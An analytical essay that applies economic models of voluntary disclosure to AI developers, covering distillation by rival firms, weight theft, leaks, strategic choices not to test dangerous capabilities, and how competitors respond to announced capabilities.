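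Copiers want the newest and strongest model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The only one that involved Fable or Mythos-class models, the company's most capable, was a case of distillation.

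How much the copiers gained is far less certain. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategies and asserted that it made the companies' work significantly faster and cheaper, but they gave no measurement of either effect.

Some of the details are also hard to reconcile. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but both came out after mid-2025. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, around 1% of its February total. If distillation was the core of DeepSeek's strategy, most of the material must have come from other companies' models or from traffic that Anthropic missed.

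*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a defender of the accused companies, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian regards distillation as a standard industry technique and the allegations as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common but objects to its use without permission. It also has an interest in the argument, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and cites the copying as a reason for them. The dispute over permission has little bearing on disclosure, because a developer loses as much of its lead whether or not the copier broke any rules.

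OpenAI's o1 may also have helped DeepSeek by showing that a reasoning model was possible. DeepSeek released its own, R1, in early 2025, only a few months after o1. But if the agencies are right about the copying, DeepSeek was also training on the outputs of American models at the time, and the dates alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

A developer loses more from being copied as its lead grows, because a rival can learn little from a model no better than its own. If the copier is at 50 on the capability scale and copying takes away 60% of any lead above that, the best developer keeps 70 of its 100 points, and developers below 50 lose nothing. The loss is less than half of capability at every level, so all developers still disclose. Copying would have to take away almost the whole lead to stop the unraveling.

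That calculation treats disclosure as a single act, but copiers can't train on a published benchmark score. The risk of copying is mainly a reason to delay or restrict a model's release. A developer concerned about copying can announce a strong model and give access only to customers it trusts. It can also release the model but hide the intermediate reasoning, which DeepSeek and Moonshot, another of the accused companies, both tried to extract from Claude.

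One defence the agencies recommend is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers, which makes a released model less useful as evidence. An independent tester who sends thousands of similar questions from a new account may look like a copier. If the company degrades the answers, the tester will underrate the model without knowing the answers were degraded. Testers can avoid this by identifying themselves, but then they can't be sure they are getting the same answers as ordinary customers.

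### Becoming a target for theft

A thief who steals a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, gets the model itself instead of an imitation. The theft can happen before release, when there are no public outputs to copy. Withholding a model after announcing it therefore protects the developer against copying but not against theft. The announcement may even make theft more attractive, because it reveals a valuable model that nobody can get any other way.

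There is less evidence about the theft of models than about copying. A company can count suspicious requests to its own service, but it may never notice a theft, and it has reasons to keep quiet if it does. The copying campaigns do show strong demand. Chen and Zhang relay a claim from Anthropic's letter that distillation would help China match the abilities of its Mythos Preview model sooner. A rival willing to run tens of thousands of false accounts for an imperfect copy would presumably value the original much more.

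Part of the cost of disclosure is security spending, which a developer incurs whether or not anyone attacks. This spending is modest in ordinary industries. Even financial institutions, which have much to protect, spent an average of only 0.48% of revenue on cybersecurity in one survey. For AI developers, it may rise more sharply near the top of the capability ranking, because a state that wants the world's best model has little reason to steal the fifth best.

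A jump of that kind can reverse the prediction of the fixed-cost model. Suppose disclosure is free for developers up to 80 but costs those above 80 60 points, because it attracts well-funded thieves. As in the earlier example of an alarmed audience, there is an equilibrium in which only developers in the middle disclose, here those between about 43 and 80. Even a developer at 100 would have only 40 left after disclosing, which is less than the silent group's average of about 43. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, but it leaves some developers worse off and none better off.

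A loss of 60 points is very large, and a smaller one would not have this effect. If the best developers lost only 20 points to theft, even a developer just above 80 would keep about 60 after disclosing, and full disclosure would again be the only outcome. Theft is therefore a good explanation for silence about a capability that a government would try very hard to steal, such as an unusual ability to break into computer systems, but a weak one for silence about a somewhat better writing assistant.

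### Leaks as a reason to speak first

In the models so far, a silent developer can keep its secret for as long as it likes. In practice, employees talk and suppliers notice things. If the chance of a leak is 5% a week, a secret has a 54% chance of lasting 12 weeks. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022), in *Information Leaks and Voluntary Disclosure*, analyse how this risk changes the decision to disclose.

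A leak can make a developer pay for disclosure that it never chose. Suppose a leak gives rivals useful hints but tells investors too little to judge the model, and does a fraction δ of the harm that full disclosure would have done. If π is the chance of a leak, silence saves the developer only c(1 − πδ) on average. When outsiders know that the developer has a model to show, the condition in Ebert and colleagues' paper then simplifies to:

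T = 2c(1 − πδ)

When c is 20 and π and δ are both one half, the threshold falls from 40 to 30. Developers between those levels now disclose, because silence no longer protects them enough to justify the lower valuation.

Leaks also change what outsiders believe when they are unsure whether a developer has anything to show. Suppose they put the chance that it does at 80%, and disclosure is free. The thresholds below follow from the paper's model if the developer cares only about its immediate valuation:

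| Risk of a leak if the developer stays silent | Disclosure threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 31 |
| 50%, revealing only that the developer is hiding something | 25 |
| 50%, revealing its exact capability | 37 |

A leak encourages disclosure most when it reveals that a developer is hiding something but not what it is. Outsiders then conclude that the developer had bad news and value it at the average of all developers that hide. A developer near the disclosure threshold is better than that average, so it discloses before a leak can happen to avoid being valued that way.

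A leak that reveals everything poses no such threat, because the developer gets the same valuation it would have got by disclosing. The possibility of such leaks also makes silence more attractive, because when no leak has appeared, outsiders think it more likely that there was nothing to leak and so value a silent developer more highly.

More frequent leaks can therefore reduce disclosure. In one of Ebert and colleagues' examples, where nine leaks in ten reveal everything, the disclosure threshold rises with the chance of a leak until it peaks at 36, when that chance is 72%, and then falls. Ebert and colleagues predict that leaks will encourage disclosure most in industries with complicated products, where outsiders struggle to interpret what they learn. AI is plausibly one of these. Investors who hear a rumour that a company has finished a large training run learn that it has a new model,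 but very little about how good the model is.

The effect also depends on how soon the developer needs a good valuation. In a model by Ebert and colleagues, a manager can respond after a leak. Once outsiders know that he has information, the original unraveling argument applies and he discloses. A manager who cares mainly about the long run can therefore wait and correct the market after a leak, while one who cares about today's price has to disclose before it. In early 2020, leaks about production problems with the iPhone 12 led to speculation about a delay of several months, and Apple's share price dropped. In July its finance chief announced that the delay would be only a few weeks. An AI developer that is raising money has more reason to disclose before a rumour spreads than one that has just finished.

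Even without a leak, a patient developer may hide a result and publish it later if rivals can do less harm with old news. Ebert and colleagues find such delays when managers are patient enough. Trade secrets in AI lose value quickly because rivals often catch up within months, so a developer that is silent about a method may be planning to publish it once it gives little advantage.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Ebert and colleagues cite a 2017 model by Banerjee and Kim in which managers respond to the risk of leaks by telling their own staff less. This reduces leaks but makes the firm perform worse. Research would probably suffer in the same way if the people improving an AI model could not see one another's results.

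A developer that wants to keep information private must also hide any actions that would reveal it. *Voluntary Disclosure in Leader-Follower Games* (2022) models a firm that moves first while a competitor watches. To keep its information private, the leader has to choose a worse action than it otherwise would, so it discloses more. For example, a developer with an unexpectedly strong internal model might want to order far more computing power at once. If rivals can see the order, the developer must either buy less than it needs or accept that they will guess the reason.

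## When nobody is sure who knows what

Even when disclosure is free, a developer can stay silent without revealing that it is withholding something if outsiders are unsure whether it has anything to disclose. Economists call this uncertain information endowment. Ronald Dye modelled it in 1985, and Jung and Kwon extended his analysis in 1988.

### A silence with two explanations

Suppose a developer has no evidence with probability p, and otherwise knows its capability x. If it has no evidence, it can't prove that it has none. Silence can therefore come from a developer with nothing to show, whose expected capability is the average μ, or from one that is hiding a capability below the disclosure threshold T. Smith weights the two by how common they are:

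P(silence) = [pμ + (1 − p)F(T) E[x | x ≤ T]] / [p + (1 − p)F(T)]

A developer at the threshold is indifferent, so T equals P(silence). The algebra is shorter if capability runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. With scores spread evenly, μ is 1/2, F(T) is T and the average below the threshold is T/2, which gives:

T = [p/2 + (1 − p)T²/2] / [p + (1 − p)T]

Multiplying out and collecting terms leaves:

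p(T − 1/2) + (1 − p)T²/2 = 0

The solution is T = √p/(1 + √p).

| Chance that the developer has no evidence | Disclosure threshold | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 20% | 0.31 | 55% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.47 | 11% |

Even slight doubt about whether a developer has anything to disclose lets a surprising number of developers withhold bad results. If only one developer in a hundred has nothing to disclose, those in the bottom 9% of the scale can still stay silent.

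The disclosure threshold stays below the average, μ, however large the doubt. The value of silence is a weighted average of μ and something lower, so it must be below μ, and any developer whose model is worth more than that prefers to disclose. Doubt of this kind can therefore keep only below-average developers silent, while a fixed disclosure cost can keep above-average ones silent too. If a silent developer later turns out to have had an above-average model, doubt alone can't have been the reason for its silence.

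"Average" here means what outsiders already expect of that developer. Suppose they can tell from a company's public model that its internal one is between 0.7 and 0.8, and think there is a 20% chance that it has no new model to show. The threshold is then about 0.73. A company at 0.72 stays silent because its model is worse than outsiders expected from it, even if that model is the best in the world. Smith shows that, for the normal distribution, the chance of disclosure doesn't depend on the average. A developer known to be strong is therefore no more likely to disclose than one known to be weak.

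The direction reverses when a developer wants to look weak, for example to a regulator worried about a dangerous capability, because high capability is then bad news. With p at one half, developers with capability above 0.59 would stay silent and those below would disclose, if they could prove how little their models can do.

### What outsiders don't know about AI developers

Outsiders often don't know whether a training run has finished. Charnock and colleagues count news of a new run, well before release, among the business information that a developer might not want competitors to have. The doubt shrinks as time passes. Suppose that after each release, a developer has a one-in-five chance every month of finishing its next model. The chance that it still has nothing to show is 80% after one month, 51% after three and 21% after seven. If outsiders applied Dye's model afresh each month, the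 threshold would fall from 0.47 to 0.42 and then 0.31. Silence soon after a release therefore reveals very little, while a long silence is a worse sign. (This leaves out the possibility that a developer with a mediocre model is waiting for a better one.)

Outsiders may not know whether a developer ran a particular test on an existing model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know how their models performed on internal evaluations but have not disclosed much of this information. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological terrorism.

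The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) failed four of nine companies on risk assessment: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades rest on public documents and a survey, which three of the four did not return. A company that never tests would look much the same on this evidence as one that tests but withholds the results.

A developer may not know what its own model can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described predicting a model's abilities before training it as "like a fun guessing game for us". Testing the finished model doesn't settle the matter. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before its staff use a model widely. A company that waits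 until afterwards can honestly say in the meantime that it doesn't know those risks.

These doubts are stronger for some capabilities than for others. A company that sells a coding model has surely measured how well it codes, so p is close to zero once outsiders know that the model exists. Outsiders have much more reason to doubt that the same company has measured whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

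An evaluator can remove some of the doubt without revealing a score. When METR reported on an unreleased Anthropic model that had finished training, outsiders learned that the model existed. If an evaluator could also confirm that a developer had nothing new, developers withholding poor scores could no longer be mistaken for those with nothing to report. If the chance of having nothing to show were 20%, the score below which developers stay silent would fall from 0.31 to zero, at least if disclosure had no downside for them.

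### Choosing not to test

So far luck has determined p, but a developer can also decide not to find out. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows that, paradoxically, a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

Suppose a test costs 0.02, disclosure is voluntary, a developer doesn't know its score beforehand, and outsiders can't see whether it has run the test. If outsiders believed that nobody tested, they would value a silent developer at 0.5. The developer could then test in secret, publish any score above 0.5 and hide the rest. This would raise its average valuation to 0.625, a gain much larger than the cost of the test. Outsiders know this, so they can't go on believing that nobody tests. If they assume instead that everyone tests, unraveling reduces the value of a silent developer to zero. A developer then has to test and disclose,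 because it would get nothing by skipping the test and an average of 0.48, after the cost of the test, by running it.

If the law forces every developer that tests to publish the result, silence proves that a developer didn't test, so outsiders value that developer at 0.5. Testing would bring the same valuation on average, less the cost of the test, so the developer is better off not testing.

For AI, this logic fits dangerous capabilities better than commercial ones. A company can't improve a coding model without measuring it, whatever the disclosure rules are. A test of whether a model helps with weapons has much less commercial value, and the company's own safety policy may require safeguards or a delay after a bad result, even if the company never publishes it. Such a policy can discourage testing in the same way as mandatory disclosure, since the developer can't ignore a result it doesn't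 like.

xAI's record is a poor fit for this explanation. The Future of Life Institute found no data on AI research ability in the company's dangerous-capability evaluations, but also no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to its decisions about deployment. A bad result would have committed xAI to very little, so it had little to gain from strategic ignorance. Neglect, or a test that xAI ran and kept private, seems more likely.

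Suspicion can also lead to more testing. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a 2009 model by Henry in which a sender chooses how much costly research to do. When outsiders can't observe the amount, the sender may do extra research to counter their suspicion that it has published only the favourable part. An AI company whose rivals all publish twenty benchmark scores might run twenty benchmarks for the same reason, even if five would be enough to describe the model.

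Developers also choose what kind of test to run. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that a seller ends up with the test and disclosure policy that minimize the value of silence. The equilibrium threshold in Dye's model also minimizes that value. With p at 0.2, silence is worth 0.31 at the equilibrium threshold, compared with 0.32 if developers hid scores below 0.2 and 0.33 if they hid scores below 0.5. Developers keep joining the silent group as long as their scores are below its average, and each one that joins lowers the average.

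DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test. AI developers often report on dangerous capabilities this way, stating whether a model has crossed a threshold but not how close it came.

Cheaper tests may not solve the problem. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), as the cost of testing approaches zero, the sender ends up choosing evidence that gives both sides their worst possible equilibrium outcome. In an earlier model that the paper discusses, nearly every sender takes the test when testing costs almost nothing. The results differ because the models rest on different assumptions about the sender's tests and costs, and there is little evidence about which model better fits an AI company.

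### What the rival already knows

A developer may be just as unsure about its rivals' knowledge. Suppose it would lose L if a rival learned its secret, but there is a chance r that the rival has already worked it out. The expected cost of disclosure is then:

c = (1 − r)L

If scores are evenly spread, the fixed-cost threshold is twice the cost, or 2(1 − r)L. Suppose L is 0.3. If the rival certainly doesn't know (r = 0), developers scoring below 0.6 stay silent. If there is an even chance that the rival knows (r = 0.5), the threshold falls to 0.3. A developer scoring 0.45 would stay silent in the first case and disclose in the second, even though its model is the same.

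A developer decides whether to publish based on its estimate of r, which may be badly wrong. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic had both known the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, and each had thought it was the only one that did. Each would have been keeping a secret that gave it no advantage over the other. Employees who move between companies bring both secrets and information about what rivals know, so a company that hires from its competitors may become more willing to publish.

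The chance that a rival already knows is probably lower for more advanced results. Suppose it falls steadily from 1 at the bottom of the capability scale to 0 at the top, so that r = 1 − x. The expected loss from disclosing is then Lx, which is proportional to capability. With L at 0.3, the average loss is 0.15, the same as when r was one half for everyone. But because developers lose less than half of their capability by disclosing, the earlier result for proportional losses implies that full disclosure is the only equilibrium. A forecaster therefore has to estimate which developers' secrets rivals are likely to know, as well as how many they know overall.

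### Cost and doubt together

The fixed-cost model assumes that outsiders know the developer has evidence, and Dye's model assumes that disclosure is free. In 2021, Verrecchia and two co-authors combined the two. A manager learns the firm's value, which is evenly spread between 0 and 1, with probability q, and pays c to disclose it. The same indifference condition as before then gives the chance that the firm discloses:

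Pr(disclosure) = 1 − cq − √(c²q² − q + 1)

An increase in q encourages disclosure, because outsiders become more suspicious of silence, while an increase in c discourages it. The researchers argue that the two often rise together. A manager who is spending heavily on a large project is more likely to have learned something important about it, and would also give away more by disclosing it. Write s for the scale of the project, from 0 to 1, and suppose that q = s and c = s/2:

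| Scale of the project | Chance that the manager is informed | Cost of disclosure | Chance of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.15 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.30 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.40 | 13% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0% |

Disclosure is most common among firms with medium-sized projects. Firms with small projects rarely have anything to disclose, while those with the largest projects always have something but would lose too much by disclosing it.

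The researchers tested for this shape in about 45,000 annual observations of listed companies from 2004 to 2016. They measured disclosure by whether a company published any forecast, whether it forecast its capital spending, and whether it volunteered information about its products and markets in a securities filing. On all three measures, disclosure was highest among companies with moderate capital spending and lower among those that spent the least or the most. They found a similar hump when they ranked companies by how much they depended on a few major customers, although the peak came earlier, in the second-lowest fifth.

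This is good evidence for the hump but weaker evidence for its cause, because the researchers could not observe what managers knew or what disclosure would have cost them. Another explanation is possible, but it would have to explain why the relationship changes direction at a similar point in two different settings, which is harder than explaining a simple rise or fall.

For AI developers, the scale of the project might be the size of a training run. A small experiment may produce nothing worth reporting. Outsiders can be fairly sure that a company learned something from its largest run, but the results may be those it most wants to keep from rivals. The most detailed voluntary disclosures should then concern work of moderate importance. This prediction applies more to differences between projects of different sizes than to the range of capability scores a single project might produce. At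 any given project size, firms in the model still disclose only their better results.

### Costs that only the developer knows

Outsiders may also be unsure what disclosure would cost a developer. They rarely know whether it is about to raise money, how easily rivals could copy its latest method or how much legal trouble it expects. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, build this doubt into a general model, in which the firm privately learns both its value x and its disclosure cost c. It discloses when:

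x − c ≥ P(silence)

The older models are special cases. If the cost has a single known value, the result is the fixed-cost model. If the cost is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye's model, because having no evidence is equivalent to facing an infinite disclosure cost. The cost can also be negative if a firm would benefit from a reputation for openness or face a penalty for hiding something.

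This helps explain why companies often announce bad news. The older models can't explain it, because a model with a single threshold predicts that companies never disclose anything below it. Bertomeu and colleagues examined 19,060 annual observations of whether a company forecast its earnings. On average, the forecasts were somewhat better than analysts had expected, but they ranged from very good to very bad. Companies also often withheld mildly good news, which Dye's model rules out.

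In units of the standard deviation of earnings, the paper estimates an average disclosure cost of 1.8. Costs had a standard deviation of 4.0, about six times the 0.65 for managers' own expectations about earnings. If costs follow the bell curve the paper assumes, about a third of companies had a negative cost and would have gained from disclosing even mildly disappointing news. Silence lowered the rational estimate of a company's earnings by only 0.11.

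These figures probably exaggerate the role of cost in the ordinary sense. The estimated cost includes everything that affects disclosure apart from the news, including habit and company policy. The estimates also assume that a company's cost is unrelated to its news, and they change if the two are correlated. For an AI developer they very likely are, because a more capable model gives rivals more to copy.

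Even so, the estimates give reason not to infer much from one developer's silence. When disclosure costs vary widely and each developer alone knows its own, a strong developer may stay silent while a weak one discloses. A forecaster may learn more from events that change the cost, such as a coming funding round, than from guesses about the model. Bertomeu and colleagues also find that greater uncertainty about the cost reduces disclosure when the average cost is low or the uncertainty is already large. Disclosure may therefore fall when outsiders can't tell how much it would hurt a developer, even if the average cost hasn't changed.

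Full disclosure can still occur when disclosing has a cost, however. If extremely bad outcomes are common enough, outsiders place such a low value on a silent firm that even firms with bad news would rather pay to disclose it. This could apply to a developer whose silence might hide a catastrophic security failure, but not to one whose silence might hide only a mediocre benchmark score.

### Several developers at once

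Disclosures often come in groups. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) gives the example of Citibank, which reported how many of its loans to developing countries were in default. Other banks soon published similar figures. When Chambers Development wrote off some of its waste-disposal costs, other waste companies did the same. According to *Valuing Voluntary Disclosure with Competitive Interactions using a Real Options Approach* (Delaney, 2018), once a competitor discloses, a firm feels pressure to show investors that it too has something worth disclosing.

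Dye's original model shows how this pressure could work among AI developers. Suppose investors think there is a 50% chance that a company has no new reasoning model to show. The threshold is 0.41, so a company at 0.35 stays silent. Then a rival of similar size announces such a model. Investors now think the first company has probably built one too, with a 20% chance that it hasn't. The threshold falls to 0.31, and the company at 0.35 discloses. A company at 0.25 still stays silent, but investors value it at 0.31 instead of 0.41.

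In Delaney's model, two firms have invested in the same product and don't know how the market will react to the news. The first to disclose risks a bad reaction, while the second can watch the reaction before it decides. Suppose the first gains 10 from a good reaction and loses 4 from a bad one, while the second gains 6 from a good reaction and avoids a bad one by staying silent. Going first is then better than going second only if the chance of a good reaction is above one half. If it is, the firms may race to disclose. If the chance is below one half, each would rather wait for the other. If disclosing together is attractive enough, neither will go first, and they will announce at the same time or not at all.

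Other developers' evidence can also reduce a developer's incentive to disclose. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) study several senders who have separate evidence about the same question and each want to sway the same audience. When neither disclosing nor hiding is costly, each sender behaves as it would alone. More disclosure by one sender leads the others to disclose less when disclosing is costly, and more when hiding is costly.

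Suppose a developer wants investors to believe that AI will soon be able to do most AI research. Based on its own evidence, the developer puts the chance at 70%. Investors will put it at 50% if the developer says nothing. Disclosing the evidence would raise their estimate to 70%, but would also harm the developer as much as a 20-point drop in that estimate, so the developer is indifferent between disclosure and silence. Now suppose a second developer may publish evidence too. The first developer trusts its own estimate, so it expects any further evidence to move investors towards 70%. If it expects them to end up at 60% on average without its disclosure, it stays silent, because disclosing would still leave it with the equivalent of only 50%.

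The effect reverses if hiding evidence carries a 20-point penalty and disclosing it carries none. Suppose the developer's evidence puts the chance at only 30%, and silence would again leave investors at 50%. Without a second developer, it is indifferent because it gets 30 either way. If it expects another developer's evidence to lower investors' estimate to 40%, silence is worth only 20, so it discloses. Fines are one such penalty. Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million that American regulators fined Honda in 2015, after the company failed to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

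An additional source of evidence can therefore leave investors worse informed when disclosure is costly. This can happen even if the two developers want investors to believe opposite things and so can't rely on each other to make their case. Lowering the cost of disclosure can also hurt investors, because each developer discloses less when the other discloses more. *Quality Disclosure and Competition* (Levin, Peck and Ye, 2005) reached a compatible result in a different model, in which disclosing quality is costly and two firms are expected to disclose less than a monopolist.

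Kartik and colleagues assume that the senders' evidence is independent given the true answer, and they note that their conclusions change when the evidence is identical. AI developers use similar methods and benchmarks, so their evidence overlaps. The model also assumes that one sender's disclosure reveals nothing about whether another has evidence, so it leaves out the pressure that made other banks follow Citibank.

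Which effect is stronger among AI developers should depend on what investors learn from the first disclosure. If they mainly learn that a company of that size has probably built a certain kind of model, they become suspicious of its silent rivals, which are then more likely to disclose too. If investors already assume that every large developer has relevant evidence, and the disclosure mainly helps answer a question about the whole field, each rival has less reason to disclose its own evidence.

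## How a rival will respond

For a developer with close competitors, much of the disclosure decision depends on whether good news about it makes a rival slow down or speed up. A strong developer has a second reason to disclose, besides impressing investors, if the news would deter the rival, but it has a reason to stay silent if the rival would speed up to catch it.

Suppose capability runs from 0 to 1, investors value a silent developer at 0.5, and a developer at 0.7 is deciding whether to disclose its results. Disclosure would raise investors' valuation of it by 0.2. If the news also led a rival to scale back its plans, and that was worth 0.1 to the developer, the total gain would be 0.3. If the rival sped up instead, and that set the developer back by 0.3, the developer would end up 0.1 worse off than if it had stayed silent.

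Only developers that disclose pay an auditor's fee, but a rival can also react to silence if it suspects that the silent developer is strong. A developer therefore has to compare what the rival will believe after disclosure with what it will believe after silence.

### A rival that acts when its estimate passes a line

Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, restates Wagenhofer's 1990 model in a simple form. Investors and an opponent both see whether a firm discloses its value, x. If the opponent's estimate of x reaches a threshold, K, the opponent takes an action that costs the firm C. The firm tries to maximize investors' estimate of x minus any such cost.

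Suppose a developer's capability, x, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A rival speeds up if it estimates that x is at least 0.6, which lowers the developer's payoff by 0.7. A developer that discloses a capability below 0.6 gets x. One that discloses a capability of 0.6 or more gets x − 0.7, which is at most 0.3.

Suppose first that silence doesn't provoke the rival. A silent developer then gets P, the average capability of the silent group. If P is above 0.3, every developer at or above 0.6 prefers silence, and so does every developer below P. The silent group therefore runs from 0 to P and from 0.6 to 1, and its average must satisfy:

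P = [P²/2 + (1 − 0.6²)/2] / (P + 0.4)

This simplifies to P² + 0.8P − 0.64 = 0, so P is about 0.49. Only developers between about 0.49 and 0.6 disclose, roughly a tenth of the total. Among those who stay silent, the strong developers raise the average, which benefits the weak ones, and the weak ones keep it below 0.6, so the rival doesn't speed up.

Full disclosure is also an equilibrium. When every developer discloses, the one at exactly 0.6 does worst, getting 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, because 0.6 is the lowest capability that provokes pursuit. If investors and the rival assume that any silent developer is at exactly 0.6, a silent developer also gets −0.1, so no developer gains by staying silent.

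The most damaging belief about a silent developer is that it is just strong enough to be worth chasing. The sceptic in the original unraveling argument assumes that a silent developer is at zero, but that assumption doesn't work here. A silent developer would then get zero and escape pursuit, which developers between 0.6 and 0.7 would prefer to the loss from disclosing.

Both equilibria hold because in each one the audience's belief about silence is consistent with what developers do. In the first, silent developers average 0.49, as the audience believes. In the second, no developer is silent, so the audience sees nothing that contradicts its belief that a silent developer would be at 0.6. Developers have good reason to prefer the first, because it gives them 0.5 on average instead of 0.22 and no developer does worse. *Voluntary Disclosure Under Imperfect Competition*, a working paper from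 the Atlanta Federal Reserve, reports that an earlier experiment by King and Wallin in Wagenhofer's setting supported partial over full disclosure.

Strong developers can stay silent only if pursuit is costly enough. At a cost of 0.45, one equilibrium has developers below about 0.41 and between 0.6 and 0.86 staying silent, while those above 0.86 disclose and accept the pursuit. At a cost below about 0.42, full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

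Strong developers can also hide only if the rival would not speed up without news. Suppose the rival speeds up when it estimates a developer's strength at 0.4 or more, instead of 0.6, and being chased again lowers a developer's payoff by 0.7. The average developer's strength is 0.5, so the rival would chase a developer it knew nothing about. Weak developers then want to prove that they are weak, and once they do, the rival can infer that those who stay silent are strong. Full disclosure is the only equilibrium. This argument is shaky for AI because it is hard to prove that a model can't do something.

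Suijs adds a fixed cost of disclosure to the model and finds that full disclosure is then never an equilibrium, however small the cost. In the original example, a cost of 0.1 is just enough to stop every developer from disclosing. Silence is worth 0.5 when nobody discloses, and a developer slightly below 0.6 would have slightly less than that left after paying to disclose.

When the fixed cost of disclosure is very small, there can be an equilibrium in which even the weakest developers disclose. With a cost of 0.02, for example, there is one in which only developers between 0.6 and 0.64 stay silent. The rival chases them anyway, so their silence saves them only the cost of disclosure. The weakest developers pay that cost because the rival would chase them too if they stayed silent.

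### The threat of a new competitor

*Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) models a rival that has not yet entered the market. An established firm has private information about demand. Disclosing good news would raise its share price but attract a competitor, while disclosing bad news would do the reverse. As summarized in *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993), the threat of entry encourages disclosure, and full disclosure is the only equilibrium when keeping competitors out is important enough.

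For example, suppose the established firm's market is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40, and a competitor's entry would cost the firm 35. The competitor enters if it expects the market to be worth at least 60. Without news it expects 70, so it enters, and a silent firm is worth 35 (70 minus 35). A firm whose market is worth 40 does better by proving it, because the competitor then stays away and the firm keeps the full 40. The competitor can then infer from silence that the market is worth 100, so the firm can't hide good news either.

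If the competitor enters only when it expects at least 80, it stays out unless it hears good news. A firm can then stay silent and be worth 70, whether its news is good or bad. Disclosing the news would lower its value to 65 if the news is good and to 40 if it is bad. Disclosure is therefore more likely when a competitor is already inclined to enter.

Verrecchia objected that an entry game exaggerates how useful bad news is for discouraging competitors, and Darrough accepts the point. The model may still help predict what AI companies tell a large technology firm that is considering training its own frontier models. It is less useful for predicting what they tell rivals that have already spent billions training them.

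### Prices, quantities and two kinds of news

Rivals already in a market can respond by changing their output or prices. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied firms that each receive private information about demand and decide how much of it to reveal before choosing their output. In this model, the unique equilibrium is for firms to share nothing, however closely their information is correlated.

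Darrough compared this case with three others, using two firms that each commit to a disclosure policy before they learn anything:

| Private information | Firms choose output | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for both firms' products | Silence | Disclosure |
| The firm's own costs | Disclosure | Silence |

Changing either the kind of competition or the kind of information reverses whether disclosure helps a firm. When firms choose output, a firm that reveals high demand hurts itself because its rival produces more. A firm that reveals low costs gains because its rival produces less, as in the earlier Cournot example. When firms choose prices, revealing high demand helps both firms because the rival charges more. Revealing low costs hurts the firm because the rival expects it to charge a low price and cuts its own.

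The policies in the table are chosen for their average result over good and bad news, and a firm may regret its policy once it knows which it has. A firm that has promised silence about demand, for example, would like to tell its rival when demand is low. Darrough therefore also considers firms that made no promise. When such firms compete on output, it is nearly impossible for one to stay silent about demand if its rival knows it has information. In her main numerical example, firms disclose almost all of their demand information.

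Silence about costs is much easier to sustain when firms compete on price, especially if their products are close substitutes. Darrough measures substitutability from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones. In her example, the chance that a firm discloses its costs falls steeply:

| Substitutability | Rival knows the firm has cost information | Rival thinks this very unlikely |
|---|---|---|
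| 0.4 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.8 | 75.2% | 46.7% |
| 0.95 | 23.5% | 21.1% |
| 0.99 | 4.8% | 4.7% |

The firms that disclose their costs are mostly those with high costs, because they want the rival to raise its price. An AI developer that had found a much cheaper way to run its models would therefore keep quiet about it during a price war, particularly if customers could easily switch to a rival. It would have more reason to reveal that its running costs had gone up.

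When two firms compete by choosing how much to produce and their products are not too similar (substitutability below about 0.83), both would earn more if they shared what they knew about demand. But each prefers to withhold its own information whatever the other does, so neither shares. Darrough points out that a regulator could enforce a sharing arrangement that a trade association could not.

### Which case resembles AI developers

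AI developers compete in both ways. They can change the price of access to a model overnight, but they have to order chips and data centres well in advance, which is more like choosing output. The news can also concern either one developer or the whole field. Combining these gives four predictions:

- News that one developer is ahead may lead rivals to build less capacity, which favours disclosure.
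- News that an advance is possible may lead them to build more, which favours silence.
- News that one developer can serve its models more cheaply may lead rivals to cut prices, which favours silence.
- News that customers will pay more for AI may lead rivals to raise prices, which favours disclosure.

The second prediction is probably the best default for a surprising capability. The leading developers use similar methods, so one company's success is evidence of what the others could do. Their leads are also short enough for a rival to hope to catch up. The first prediction fits better when the advantage comes from something rivals can't easily get, such as a much larger supply of chips.

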